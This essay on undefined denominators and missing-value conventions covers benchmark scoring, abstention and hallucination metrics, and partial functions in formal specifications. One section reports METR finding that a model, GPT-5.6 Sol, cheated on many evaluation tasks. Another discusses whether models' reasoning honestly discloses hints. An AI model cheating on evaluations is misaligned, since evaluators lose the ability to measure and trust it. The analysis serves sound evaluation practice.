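highest mean = (r + m) / n

For Model A, these are 70/100 and 80/100. The distance between the bounds is m/n, the share of items that are missing.

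This applies supervaluation, which considers every way of filling the gaps, to an average. The ten missing items can be marked right or wrong in 1,024 ways. "Model A scored at least 70%" is true in all of them, and "Model A scored above 80%" is false in all of them. "Model A is better than Model B" is true if at least seven of the ten missing answers were right and false otherwise, so it is undetermined. Another right answer never lowers the mean, so the tester only has to check the cases where all ten are wrong and where all ten are right.

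Model A comes out ahead in 176 of the 1,024 combinations, or 17%. This is the probability that it is better only if each missing answer was as likely to be right as wrong. If Model A had a 77.8% chance of getting each missing item right, the probability would be about 84%. Bounds don't require an assumption about these chances, but they don't determine which model is better.

Bounds assume only that the missing scores exist and lie within a known range. A gap can never increase the lower bound, so a model cannot raise its guaranteed score by failing. But a model with many gaps gets a range too wide to be useful, and a metric with no maximum, such as cost, has no finite upper bound. Bounds also do not account for chance in which questions the tester chose. Model B has no gaps, but its 76% on 100 questions still has a standard error of about four points.

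Bounds suit missing values but not items that do not apply. Suppose the 100 items are tasks, and the test measures whether an agent requested permission before taking a risky action. In ten tasks, the agent took no risky action. The upper bound of 80% counts those tasks as requests for permission, and the lower bound of 70% counts them as failures to request it, but the agent had no need to request permission. Evaluators should report the rate as 70 out of 90 and note that ten tasks did not apply.

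When a log is lost and nobody knows whether the agent took a risky action, the task could be a success, a failure or inapplicable. The bounds are still 70% and 80%, because excluding a task gives a mean between those obtained by counting it as a failure and as a success. The tester can therefore calculate the bounds without knowing which of the lost tasks were applicable.

### Declaring the total undefined

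The most cautious rule is to give no total if any part is undefined or missing, as in weak Kleene logic. HandWorldBench, the benchmark for simulated hands, allows its composite score to be undefined. The rule makes sense if every part is essential, since an average of the remaining parts would measure something else. Applied strictly to a test with 10,000 items, it would discard 9,999 usable results because one was lost. It can also help the developer of a weak model, who may prefer no score to a poor one.

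Epstein gave no score to two models. The hosting company rejected all 284 calls to one of them, Gemma 4 31B. Counting these as zero would have given it the same accuracy as a model that answered every question wrongly, excluding them would have given 0/0, and the bounds would have been 0% and 100%. The only sensible choice was to report no total. The other model, Qwen 3.8 27B, returned 67 empty replies out of 284, and Epstein judged that any score would rest on a biased subset of the questions. Bounds would have been about 24 points wide, too wide to be of much use to readers. A tester who plans to withhold scores when too many results are missing should decide in advance what share is too large, so that the decision cannot depend on how well the model was doing.

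### How ConditionalQA ranked three models

ConditionalQA asks models to answer questions about policy documents and to state any conditions on their answers. Its official scoring program leaves missing predictions out of the denominator. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* traces this to how the program builds the list of scores it averages. For each reference question without a prediction, the program first sets the score to zero, but it adds a score to the list only if a prediction exists.

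Deleting one answer from a perfect file of 285 therefore left the score at 100%, while replacing it with a wrong answer lowered the score to 284/285. A file with no predictions should have scored 0, but the program crashed with a division-by-zero error. It also crashed when the test contained only the 143 yes-or-no questions, because the category for answers quoted from the document was empty.

The revised program scores a missing prediction as zero, because there was a question to answer, and assigns null to an empty category, which has nothing to score.

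*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* then used both versions to score the same answers from three models. Each model received all 285 questions, one at a time, and had to reply in JSON. An invalid reply meant a missing prediction. The table gives the answer F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference. The bounds in the last column follow from the published figures.

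| Model | Missing predictions | F1, missing excluded | F1, missing as zero | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 65.81 | 65.81 | 65.81 |
| GPT6 Luna | 24 | 61.97 | 56.75 | 56.75 to 65.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 66.22 | 53.91 | 53.91 to 72.50 |

Gemma had the highest F1 under the official program and the lowest under the revised one. The audit also reports exact matches, and versions of both metrics that take the conditions into account. Gemma ranked first on three of these four metrics when missing predictions were excluded, and last on all four when they counted as zero. Counting them as zero put Luna first on the two metrics that include conditions.

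The bounds show which parts of the F1 ranking depend on the convention. Haiku would beat Luna even if all of Luna's missing answers were perfect. The bounds don't determine whether Haiku beats Gemma. To catch up, Gemma would need an average F1 of about 64 on its 53 missing questions, slightly below its average on the questions it answered. If the missing questions were as easy for Gemma as the rest, it would finish narrowly ahead.

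Some evidence suggests that the questions with missing predictions were not typical. Gemma's predictions were missing for 24% of the questions whose answers carry conditions and 17% of the others. For Luna, the figures were 11% and 8%. These differences are small and could be chance, but they are a reason not to assume that the gaps were random.

The right total also depends on what the score should measure. A company that needs valid JSON gets nothing from an invalid reply, so zero is an accurate score. A researcher who wants to know how well Gemma understands policy documents would do better to repair the format and ask again. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* attributes the missing predictions to its own interface and does not treat the new order as a stable ranking of reasoning ability. It also notes that a scoring program could reject incomplete files.

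In the audit, eight complete prediction files from earlier research on ConditionalQA received the same scores under both programs. Published scores are therefore wrong only if they came from incomplete files, and the audit reports no such cases.

### Who should pay for a failure

Xun and colleagues score models more strictly than other recent benchmark designers do. They count refusals, unreadable replies, timeouts at the hosting company and lost results as wrong, so that every model has the same denominator and none can raise its score by declining hard questions. They add that a licensing exam tests whether answers are correct, not whether a candidate knows when to decline.

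They are more lenient when the question itself is faulty. They excluded 93 items because the Japanese health ministry had withdrawn them or had not published a single usable answer. This removes the same items for every model, so it can't favor a model that fails often.

Benchy, the benchmark-writing language, also adds a zero to the total for a failed run, but it stores the item's score as null, so a reader who disagrees can find the affected items and calculate another total. LED-BENCH counts a missing answer as zero but excludes an item on which the judge reached no decision. The exclusion seems fair because a model cannot control its judge, although the judge may fail more often on the long or confusing answers that some models write.

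Epstein excludes both calls that return nothing and replies that the scoring program cannot read, and reports their counts separately. Excluding empty calls suits a test of what models know about clinical rules, because an outage does not show that a model lacks that knowledge. The case for excluding unreadable replies is less convincing, since a clinic's software could not use them either.

The choice made little difference there. Claude Fable 5 got 111 of 135 scored questions right, or 82.2%. Counting the two missing questions as wrong, for a total of 137, would give 81.0%. That would not change its rank among the models tested in the same way, and the difference is much smaller than the width of the published 95% interval (74.9% to 87.8%).

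The 81.0% score may be too low. All ten models that Epstein tested in July have scores on at most 136 questions, while most models tested later have 137. One question was therefore probably missing from the whole July run, perhaps because Epstein reclassified an immunization question between runs. If so, only one gap was specific to Claude Fable 5, and the stricter score would be 111/136, or 81.6%. Even a simple rule like "count failures as wrong" requires the tester to know what caused each gap.

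A model may also lack an ability that an item requires. DeepSeek-R1 cannot process images, so Xun and colleagues left it out of their results for questions with images. Liu and colleagues had 123 requests that included images. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write text descriptions of the images for models that could not process them, so that they would not have to give those models zero or exclude them. Every model then has a total over the same requests, but for some models the total partly reflects how well Gemini described the images.

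*WebCoderBench* avoids some zero denominators by adding 1 to them. One of its metrics penalizes bad images, including placeholders and distorted pictures:

score = 100 × (1 − log₂(1 + bad images / (all images + 1)))

The formula gives 100 for a page with no images and 41.5 for a page whose only image is bad. (Without the added 1, it would give the second page 0.) Deleting the bad image would therefore raise the page's score to 100. That may be the right incentive if the image is decorative, but not if the user asked for an image.

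### What a value and three counts can tell a reader

EntityBench, the benchmark for generated video, records each metric as a value v with counts of evaluated (e), failed (f) and skipped (s) items. For a metric that runs from 0 to 1, a reader can recover most of the totals above:

- Failures excluded: v
- Failures as zero: ve / (e + f)
- Upper bound: (ve + f) / (e + f)
- Share of items to which the metric applied: (e + f) / (e + f + s)

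The second formula also gives the lower bound. Skipped items appear only in the last formula, so the bounds account for missing values and correctly exclude inapplicable items.

For example, suppose one system averages 0.90 on 40 scored items, with 10 failed and 50 excluded, and another averages 0.85 on 50 scored items, with none failed and 50 excluded. The first system looks better on the averages alone. Counting its failed items as zero gives it a score of 0.72, and counting them as one gives an upper bound of 0.92. It beats the second system only if it would have averaged more than 0.65 on the ten failed items.

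The counts also let a reader combine categories correctly. To get the combined value, the reader multiplies each category's value by its number of evaluated items, adds the results, and divides by the total number of evaluated items. A plain average of the values would give a category with two evaluated items as much weight as one with two hundred.

The record does not identify the items that failed. Two systems may each have ten failures on different items, so a reader cannot compare them on shared items or estimate the missing scores from question difficulty. The failed count also doesn't show whether the system or the grader was at fault. A file with one row per item, giving its score or the reason it has none, would solve both problems. Benchmarks that keep their questions secret could also publish this file, because the rows can identify items by number alone.

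## Denominators that depend on what the model does

When a rate is computed only over answered questions, a model that can abstain affects which questions are counted. Crashes also remove questions, but only by accident. A model can raise its rate by answering more selectively, without becoming more capable. If it answers nothing, the rate is 0/0.

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) tests self-consistency, a method that samples several answers to the same question and abstains if they disagree. Without it, the small language model Qwen2.5-3B answered 55.5% of a set of trivia questions correctly and 40.5% wrongly, so 57.8% of its attempts were correct. With self-consistency, 89.6% of its attempts were correct, but it answered only 14.8% of all the questions correctly.

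### Accuracy over all questions and over attempted ones

Let c, i and a be the numbers of correct, incorrect and abstained answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, defined three scores for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

overall accuracy A = c / (c + i + a)

accuracy on attempted questions C = c / (c + i)

F-score = harmonic mean of A and C = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

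The tester fixes the denominator of A, which is the number of questions, but the denominator of C depends on the model. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of 60 others. The table shows its expected results under three policies.

| Score | Answers all 100 | Answers only the 40 | Answers none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54% | 36% | 0% |
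| Accuracy on attempted questions | 54% | 90% | 0/0 |
| F-score (simplified formula) | 54% | 51% | 0% |
| Correct minus incorrect answers | 8 | 32 | 0 |

The model knows the same things in every column, yet the scores disagree about which policy is best.

The choice of denominator can also change the ranking of real models. In the Arctic test, Wilcox and colleagues found that 54.0% of ChatGPT Astra's committed answers were correct, compared with 29.1% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. But Sol almost never abstained, and it gave more correct answers in total. Half of the cases had no correct option, so a model that never abstained could get at most 50% of its committed answers right.

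### How the algebra hides a convention

As with the F1 of a class, the formula in counts has a value in some cases where the harmonic mean has none. For a model that abstains on all 100 questions, it gives 0/100, which is 0, even though C is 0/0. The change happens in the last step of the derivation:

2 / (1/A + 1/C) = 2 / ((c + i + a)/c + (c + i)/c) = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

The last step multiplies the top and bottom by c, which is valid only if c is not zero. Wei and colleagues present the two forms as equal without making an exception for c = 0. So do Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, which uses the F-score to compare ways of reducing false answers.

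Zero is a sensible F-score for a model that attempts no questions, because it is close to the scores of similar models. A model that attempts one question out of 100 and gets it right has an F-score of 2/101, or about 2%. C, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, has no such natural value, because a single attempt makes it either 0% or 100%.

However, the simplified formula also gives 0 to a model that answers all 100 questions wrongly. On a medical help line, that model would be much worse than one that always said "I don't know". A paper that uses the F-score should therefore define it by the counts, say that it is 0 whenever c is 0, and publish the number of wrong answers next to it. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that models with quite different rates of false answers and abstentions can have identical F-scores.

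### When a guess pays

Wei and colleagues point out a loophole in the F-score. A model always raises its expected score by giving an answer it is more than 50% sure of. They credit the observation to Adam Kalai.

In fact, the threshold is usually much lower than 50%. Suppose a model's F-score would be 2c/D if it abstained on one remaining question. Answering adds 1 to D, and also adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is correct. If q is the chance of being correct, answering raises the expected score when

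(2c + 2q) / (D + 1) > 2c / D

which simplifies to q > c/D. Since c/D is half the F-score, a guess pays whenever the model's chance of being right exceeds half its current F-score.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) kept the F-score as the main metric for its corrected set of 1,000 questions, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6. A model at that level raises its score, on average, by making any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right. For a model that scores 10, the threshold is 5%, so the weakest models have the most incentive to guess. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting frontier models, says the F-score makes abstention "neither free nor fatal". This is fair, but the effect of abstaining on the score depends on how good the model already is.

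We can find the threshold for other scores in the same way:

| Score | An extra guess helps if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | The model's current accuracy on attempted questions |
| F-score | Half the current F-score |
| Correct answers minus p × incorrect answers | p / (1 + p) |

Only the first and last thresholds are independent of the model's other answers. Accuracy on attempted questions has the opposite problem from overall accuracy, because a model can maximize it by answering only the question it is most sure of.

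### Charging for wrong answers

The last row of the table shows the alternative Wei and colleagues suggest. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −p. If p is 1, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 50%. If p is 9, the chance must be above 90%. For a threshold of t, the tester sets p to t/(1 − t).

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses this rule to test whether open language models follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt. It also reports results on an equivalent scale, on which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. The two scales rank models in the same order, but the same model can look much better on one than on the other. With t at 0.9, a program that always abstains scores 0 on the first scale and 0.9 on the second, while a perfect model scores 1 on both.

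*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a current benchmark with a penalty of 1. Its index is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where p is now the number of partially correct answers. The company behind it, Artificial Analysis, released version 1.1 in October 2026 and calls the score "Net Score". Only four of the 40 models tested at launch scored above 0, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best scored 13. A program that refused every question would have matched or beaten the other 36.

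That result makes sense if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, because a user facing these questions would then have done at least as well without any of those 36 models. The penalty for wrong answers also removes the reward for wild guesses, and it gives a model that always abstains a value set by a stated rule instead of a hidden one. No model abstained on nearly every question, as the lowest attempt rate was 42%.

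One objection is that the right penalty depends on how the model is used. A wrong answer does little harm if the user checks everything, and a great deal if software acts on it immediately. Wei and colleagues call the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary". A tester can partly answer this objection by publishing c, i and a, so that readers can calculate the score for any penalty.

Penalties also magnify grading errors, so a benchmark with high penalties needs to have unusually few flawed questions. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA questions have something wrong with them. If the grader marked a perfect model wrong on all of these, its average score would fall from 1 to 0.94 with a penalty of 1, and to 0.70 with a penalty of 9.

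The grader must also decide what counts as an abstention. Under Wei and colleagues' instructions, "around 100k" is "not attempted" when the correct answer is 120k, because it neither confirms nor contradicts that figure. Siddiqui and colleagues adapted these instructions so that off-topic replies and replies that only repeat the question count as incorrect. Otherwise, a model could raise its accuracy on attempted questions by producing nonsense. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compares two scores for the model OLMo 3 Final. In one, a reply counts as an abstention only if a phrase in its first sentence marks it as one. This difference in counting abstentions alone accounts for 0.273 of the 0.309 gap between them, on a scale where a perfect model gets 1.

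Another approach is to fix both denominators by choosing two sets of questions in advance. *RevisitQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about short videos, calculates the share of answerable questions a model gets right and the share of uncertain ones on which it abstains, then takes the harmonic mean. A model that always abstains or never abstains scores 0 because it fails one set completely. Only a model that failed completely on both sets would have an undefined score.

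This design requires the tester to know which questions deserve an abstention, which is harder when that depends on what a particular model knows. Altinisik and colleagues define recall as correct answers divided by correct answers plus unnecessary abstentions, meaning abstentions on questions the model could have answered. Nobody can observe what a model would have said if it had not abstained, so they leave recall blank for the original models. For a modified model, they count an abstention as unnecessary if the original answered that question correctly. Qwen2.5-3B with self-consistency has a precision of 89.6%, which does not reflect its unnecessary abstentions, but a recall of only 26.8%. The count of unnecessary abstentions may be somewhat too high, because the original model may have got some of those questions right by luck.

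### Which answers a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Benchmarks use the name "hallucination rate" for several different fractions:

- Wrong answers out of all questions, i/(c + i + a). *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses this definition, and separately reports the error rate among answered questions.
- Wrong answers out of attempted questions, i/(c + i). This is 1 − C, and is undefined for a model that always abstains.
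- Wrong answers out of everything the model did not get right, i/(i + a), with partial answers added to the denominator if the benchmark allows them. Artificial Analysis uses this version. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, has a similar one that counts refusals among the incorrect responses.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, Claude 3 Haiku looks much safer than GPT-4o when the denominator is all questions, because Haiku got 19.6% wrong and GPT-4o 60.8%. But Haiku attempted only about a quarter of the questions. Of the questions each model attempted, Haiku got 79.4% wrong and GPT-4o 61.4%.

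In a cleaner comparison, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026, *KGHaluBench*) asked models for short descriptions of randomly chosen people, works and other things, including three specific facts about each. An automatic filter first compared each response with a reference description and classified it as aligned, hallucinated or abstained. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were both aligned in 38.80% of cases, but Llama hallucinated less often (30.00% against 58.67%) because it abstained far more often (31.20% against 2.53%).

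Those percentages are shares of all responses. Robertson and colleagues' formal hallucination rate excludes abstentions from the denominator, which makes the models look more alike. The last row below applies the third definition to the same figures.

| Denominator | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 30.00% | 58.67% | 28.7 points |
| Responses other than abstentions | 43.64% | 60.21% | 16.6 points |
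| Responses that were not aligned | 49.0% | 95.9% | 46.9 points |

The right row depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The first measures how often a request ends in a hallucination, and the second shows how far a user can trust a response that the model chose to give. The third measures how a model behaves when it lacks a good answer. It is useful for studying overconfidence, but it can get worse as a model improves. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, the rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, even though it gives no more wrong answers than before.

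The third rate is also undefined for a perfect model and unstable for a nearly perfect one. A model that gets 999 of 1,000 questions right has a hallucination rate of 100% if it answers the last one wrongly and 0% if it declines to answer.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists the weights in Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index as of 2 November 2026, including 10% for accuracy on this benchmark and 5% for the "non-hallucination rate". If the latter is simply 100% minus the published hallucination rate, a program that always refuses would score 5 of those 15 points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

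The definition of a rate does not always affect the results. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested whether models could name who wrote academic papers. It compared three hallucination rates and found that they correlated above 0.98 with one another and ranked academic fields in the same order. But those rates differ mainly in how they treat invented and omitted authors, so their agreement is little evidence that rates that treat abstentions differently would also agree.

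A tester can also keep the model's behavior from changing the denominator by counting answers only on questions where the model should abstain. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) does this for questions with unreliable source material, and counts any answer as a hallucination, even a correct one. The term is misleading, since a correct answer is not a hallucination in the ordinary sense.

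### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also affect a denominator by cheating on a test, if the tester discards the runs where it cheats. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested in the same setup.

METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators run each task six times and fit a logistic curve to predict the chance of success from the human time. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%.

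The table shows how each way of counting cheating runs affects the results for two invented tasks and METR's actual estimate. Task X has one honest success, one honest failure and four cheating runs. On Task Y, the model cheats in all six runs.

| Cheating runs | Task X | Task Y | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 1/6 | 0/6 | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
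| Discarded | 1/2 | 0/0 | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 5/6 | 6/6 | Over 270 hours |

Discarding the cheating runs was not a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, such as Task Y. Long tasks matter most for a capable model because locating the curve's 50% point requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. Short tasks that it nearly always completes show only that the point lies beyond them. METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. With the cheating runs discarded, the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, which places almost no useful ceiling on the model's ability.

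METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement. The result depends heavily on which runs the evaluators identify as cheating and how they count those runs, and METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It also considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Two of the estimates are far above that limit, and the confidence interval of the third extends to 40 hours.

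METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so a model can't raise its score by cheating. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes, the resulting 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But this figure depends on both the model's ability and its willingness to follow the rules. Some of the runs counted as failures might have succeeded without cheating, so 11.3 hours is a poor upper estimate for a tester who wants to know how dangerous the model's abilities could be. It isn't a guaranteed lower bound either, because any cheating that METR missed may have counted as success.

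METR conducted the evaluation under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Honest reasoning, when a hint has an effect

Some safety metrics are conditional on the model's behavior by design. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who monitor them want to know whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer. One test asks the model the same question twice, once with a hint such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

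In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) ran this test with difficult science questions. They kept only the questions on which a hint changed the answer, and had four language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The reasoning acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

The restriction makes sense because reasoning can't disclose a hint's influence if the hint had none. But if no hint changes a model's answers, the model's faithfulness rate is 0/0, like the permission rate of an agent that takes no risky actions. That result is good evidence that these hints don't easily sway the model, but it doesn't show whether the model's reasoning would disclose the influence of something else.

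Even when the faithfulness rate is defined, it covers only the questions where a hint changed the model's answer, so two models can be scored on different sets of questions. Suppose Model A changes its answer on 50 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 45 of them, while Model B changes its answer on 4 and acknowledges the hint in 2. Model A's faithfulness rate is 90% and Model B's is 50%, but Model A left the hint's influence unacknowledged five times and Model B only twice. Training a model to resist hints could therefore lower its faithfulness rate while reducing the number of misleading explanations. Reporting the share of all questions on which a hint changed the answer, and the share on which it did so without acknowledgment, would reveal this. Both shares have a fixed denominator, so they remain defined when no hint changes an answer.

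Jia and colleagues also propose measures that do not require a hint. One estimates how sensitive the answer is to the text of the reasoning compared with the text of the question. Several of these measures ranked the two models in the same order as the hint test, but one reversed the order. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have had an even chance of matching the hint test's order.

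## Division by zero in formal specifications

A formal specification describes what a system should do in a mathematical language, so that people can prove properties of the system and software can check the proofs. Lovert (2013), in *On the Mechanisation of the Logic of Partial Functions*, points out that writing a specification can expose inconsistencies and design flaws. But ordinary two-valued logic assumes that every expression has a value, and some expressions in a specification may not have one.

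Consider a safety rule for a car that follows another: "The time to collision, gap divided by closing speed, is at least 2 seconds." The closing speed is how fast the gap is shrinking, so the rule is

gap / closing speed ≥ 2

If one car follows another 20 m behind at the same speed, the closing speed is 0 and the time to collision is 20/0, which is undefined. The cars are not getting any closer, but it is not obvious whether they satisfy a rule based on time to collision.

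Division is a partial function, meaning that it gives no result for some of the inputs it accepts. Specifications contain many others, such as taking the first item of a list (which may be empty) or looking up a name in a directory (which may not contain it). A function can also be partial because its calculation never ends. Lovert uses an example that the computer scientist Cliff Jones promoted as a test case:

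zero(i) = 0 if i = 0, and otherwise zero(i − 1)

zero(5) counts down to 0 and stops, but zero(−1) counts down forever.

These gaps are easy to overlook. Lovert writes that Mark Saaltink, who wrote a proof tool for the specification language Z, reported in 1997 that all 400 published Z specifications he had analyzed contained errors caused by undefined expressions. This suggests that care alone is not enough to prevent such errors, though it doesn't show how serious they were.

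### Totalisation

One solution is to give a function an arbitrary value wherever it is undefined. Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof), sets x/0 to 0. It also sets the square root of a negative real number to 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 to 0. Under this convention, someone writing a safety rule can write just the ratio, without a separate case for a zero denominator.

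Defining x/0 as 0 makes proofs shorter. Paulson (2021) notes in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* that many laws of division then hold without conditions. For example, (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z holds even when z is 0, because both sides are 0. Some laws still need a condition, such as x/x = 1, which fails when x is 0.

Lean's convention gives the two cars at equal speeds a time to collision of 0 seconds, so they count as violating the rule. Two cars that keep a steady 20 m gap get the same time as two cars that are about to touch.

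This false alarm is safe only by luck. Suppose another rule requires a car to be able to stop within 5 seconds, where the stopping time is speed divided by deceleration. If the brakes fail completely, the deceleration is 0. A car moving at 20 m/s then has a stopping time of 20/0, which Lean evaluates to 0 seconds, so the car meets the rule even though its brakes don't work.

Running software usually behaves differently. Floating-point arithmetic gives infinity for 20/0, so the equal-speed cars pass and the car without brakes fails. Both results are sensible, but opposite to Lean's. An engineer could prove something about the rule in Lean and then install a program that uses the same formula but behaves differently. Wayne remarks in *divide by zero* that a definition that is good for a theorem prover is not necessarily good for a programming language.

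Even in floating-point arithmetic, whether the rule is satisfied depends on the sign of the zero, because the format has both a positive and a negative zero. Dividing 20 by negative zero gives minus infinity, which fails the rule. A program can produce a negative zero by calculating that the gap is growing at a rate of 0 and then reversing the sign.

Paulson defends totalisation as "conservative", in the logician's sense that it proves nothing new about anything else. A theorem that doesn't mention division is safe even if its proof divides by zero, because the odd division function is then only a tool within the proof. A theorem that does mention division is still true of the function that Lean calls division. This is a good defense of the proofs, but it doesn't help with the time-to-collision rule, which contains a division in its statement, unless whoever wrote the rule really meant the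 time to be 0 when the speeds are equal.

Lovert also objects that totalisation produces theorems nobody wants, such as 0/0 = 0. The method works less well for functions like zero, because no program can determine in general which calculations never end and so need an arbitrary value.

### Leaving the value unspecified

A more cautious author can say that 20/0 is some number without saying which, an approach Lovert calls underspecification. The logic remains two-valued, so "20/0 is at least 2 or less than 2" is true, but nobody can prove either half. The rule therefore doesn't determine whether the cars at equal speeds comply, which is better than a false answer. The author writes the same ratio as before, but anyone who wants to prove that the cars comply will have to add a condition for closing speeds of 0.

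However, an unspecified value can have more properties than the author intended. If the author declares that a time to collision is never negative, then 20/0 must be at least 0. Lovert describes an extreme case, also from Jones, in which a type contains only the number 0. The first item of an empty list of that type is supposedly unspecified but must be 0.

In another of Paulson's examples, α is defined as the natural number that is less than 0. No such number exists, so α could be any natural number, but we can still prove that α < α + 1. We can also prove that α equals the smallest even prime greater than 2, because no number fits either description and the logic gives all such descriptions the same value. If a specification defines 20/0 as "the number that gives 20 when multiplied by 0", and 30/0 similarly, then 20/0 = 30/0. A proof that relies on such an equation would be valid, but its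 conclusion would depend on this convention rather than on facts about cars.

Underspecification is a natural choice when an author deliberately leaves a decision to the programmer, such as which of two equally short routes a robot takes. A division by zero more often means that the author forgot a case, and underspecification doesn't reveal the omission until somebody attempts a proof.

### Proving that every expression has a value

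Some tools accept a division only after the author shows that the denominator is not zero. In the proof assistant PVS, the denominator must belong to the type of nonzero numbers, and the tool produces a list of conditions for the author to prove. In Agda, another proof assistant, division takes a proof that the denominator is nonzero as one of its inputs. Mulligan (2015) explains in *618*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that Agda first tries to find this proof itself, and the author has to supply it only if Agda can't.

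The original rule would fail this check, because nothing stops two cars from driving at the same speed. The author would have to add a guard:

If closing speed > 0, then gap / closing speed ≥ 2

This version gives the right verdict for equal speeds under every treatment described here. Writing it also requires the author to consider equal speeds before anyone builds the car, which is the main advantage of the approach.

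The disadvantage is extra work, because no program can settle all such conditions automatically and the author may have to prove some by hand. Lovert adds that in one version of this approach, the conditions can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

The order of a formula's parts can also matter. PVS may accept "If p, then q" but reject "If not q, then not p", although the two are equivalent in ordinary logic. The guarded rule has this problem when restated as "If gap / closing speed < 2, then closing speed ≤ 0", because the division now comes before anything has ruled out a speed of zero.

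A definedness proof also doesn't show that the rule is right. An author might write "If closing speed ≠ 0" as the guard because that is all the tool requires. If the gap is 20 m and the cars are separating at 5 m/s, the closing speed is −5 m/s and the ratio is −4 seconds. The ratio is defined, but the cars fail the rule even though they are moving apart.

### The Logic of Partial Functions

The computer scientists Barringer, Cheng and Jones proposed the Logic of Partial Functions in 1984. It uses Kleene's strong truth tables and underlies the Vienna Development Method (VDM), an established method for specifying software. A specification in this logic can use either the original ratio or the guarded rule. When the closing speed is 0, the ratio gives U (undefined), while the guarded rule gives T (true) even if its division is written first.

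The zero function shows the advantage of a logic in which the order of the parts doesn't matter. Consider the claim

zero(i) = 0 or zero(−i) = 0

For every nonzero integer i, one half of the claim is true and the calculation in the other half never ends. The sign of i determines which half is true. A logic that evaluates from left to right fails for half of these integers, whichever order the two parts of the claim are in, but the Logic of Partial Functions makes the claim true for all of them.

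The drawback is that some familiar methods of proof no longer work. To prove "If p, then q" in ordinary logic, we assume p and derive q. In the Logic of Partial Functions, we also have to show that p has a value. Otherwise we could assume p, derive p, and conclude "If p, then p", which is undefined when p is undefined. Proof by contradiction has a similar problem, because p might be undefined even when "not p" leads to a contradiction.

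Lovert shows that these extra steps can be small. A worked proof that zero(i) = 0 whenever i is at least 0 needs only one, which is to show that "i is at least 0" has a value. This is trivial because i is a whole number. After that, the proof of the claim about zero(i) and zero(−i) is exactly as it would be in ordinary logic. The larger obstacle in practice is that most automatic provers work in two-valued logic. Lovert's thesis is mainly an attempt to adapt resolution, a standard proof method.

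### Rewriting the rule

The table shows how each approach evaluates the original, unguarded rule in four situations. It omits definedness proofs because a tool that requires them would reject the rule before evaluating it in any situation. The last column shows the result for a rewritten rule.

| Gap | Closing speed | Lean | Floating-point | Unspecified value | Logic of Partial Functions | Gap ≥ 2 × closing speed |
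|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m/s | Pass (2 s) | Pass (2 s) | Pass | T | Pass (20 ≥ 20) |
| 20 m | 0 m/s | Fail (0 s) | Pass (∞) | Not provable either way | U | Pass (20 ≥ 0) |
| 20 m | −5 m/s | Fail (−4 s) | Fail (−4 s) | Fail | F | Pass (20 ≥ −10) |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | Fail (0 s) | Fail (NaN) | Not provable either way | U | Pass (0 ≥ 0) |

In the third row, every approach gives the same wrong answer. The division is valid, so no treatment of undefined values can correct it. The mistake is using a ratio that becomes negative when the cars are separating.

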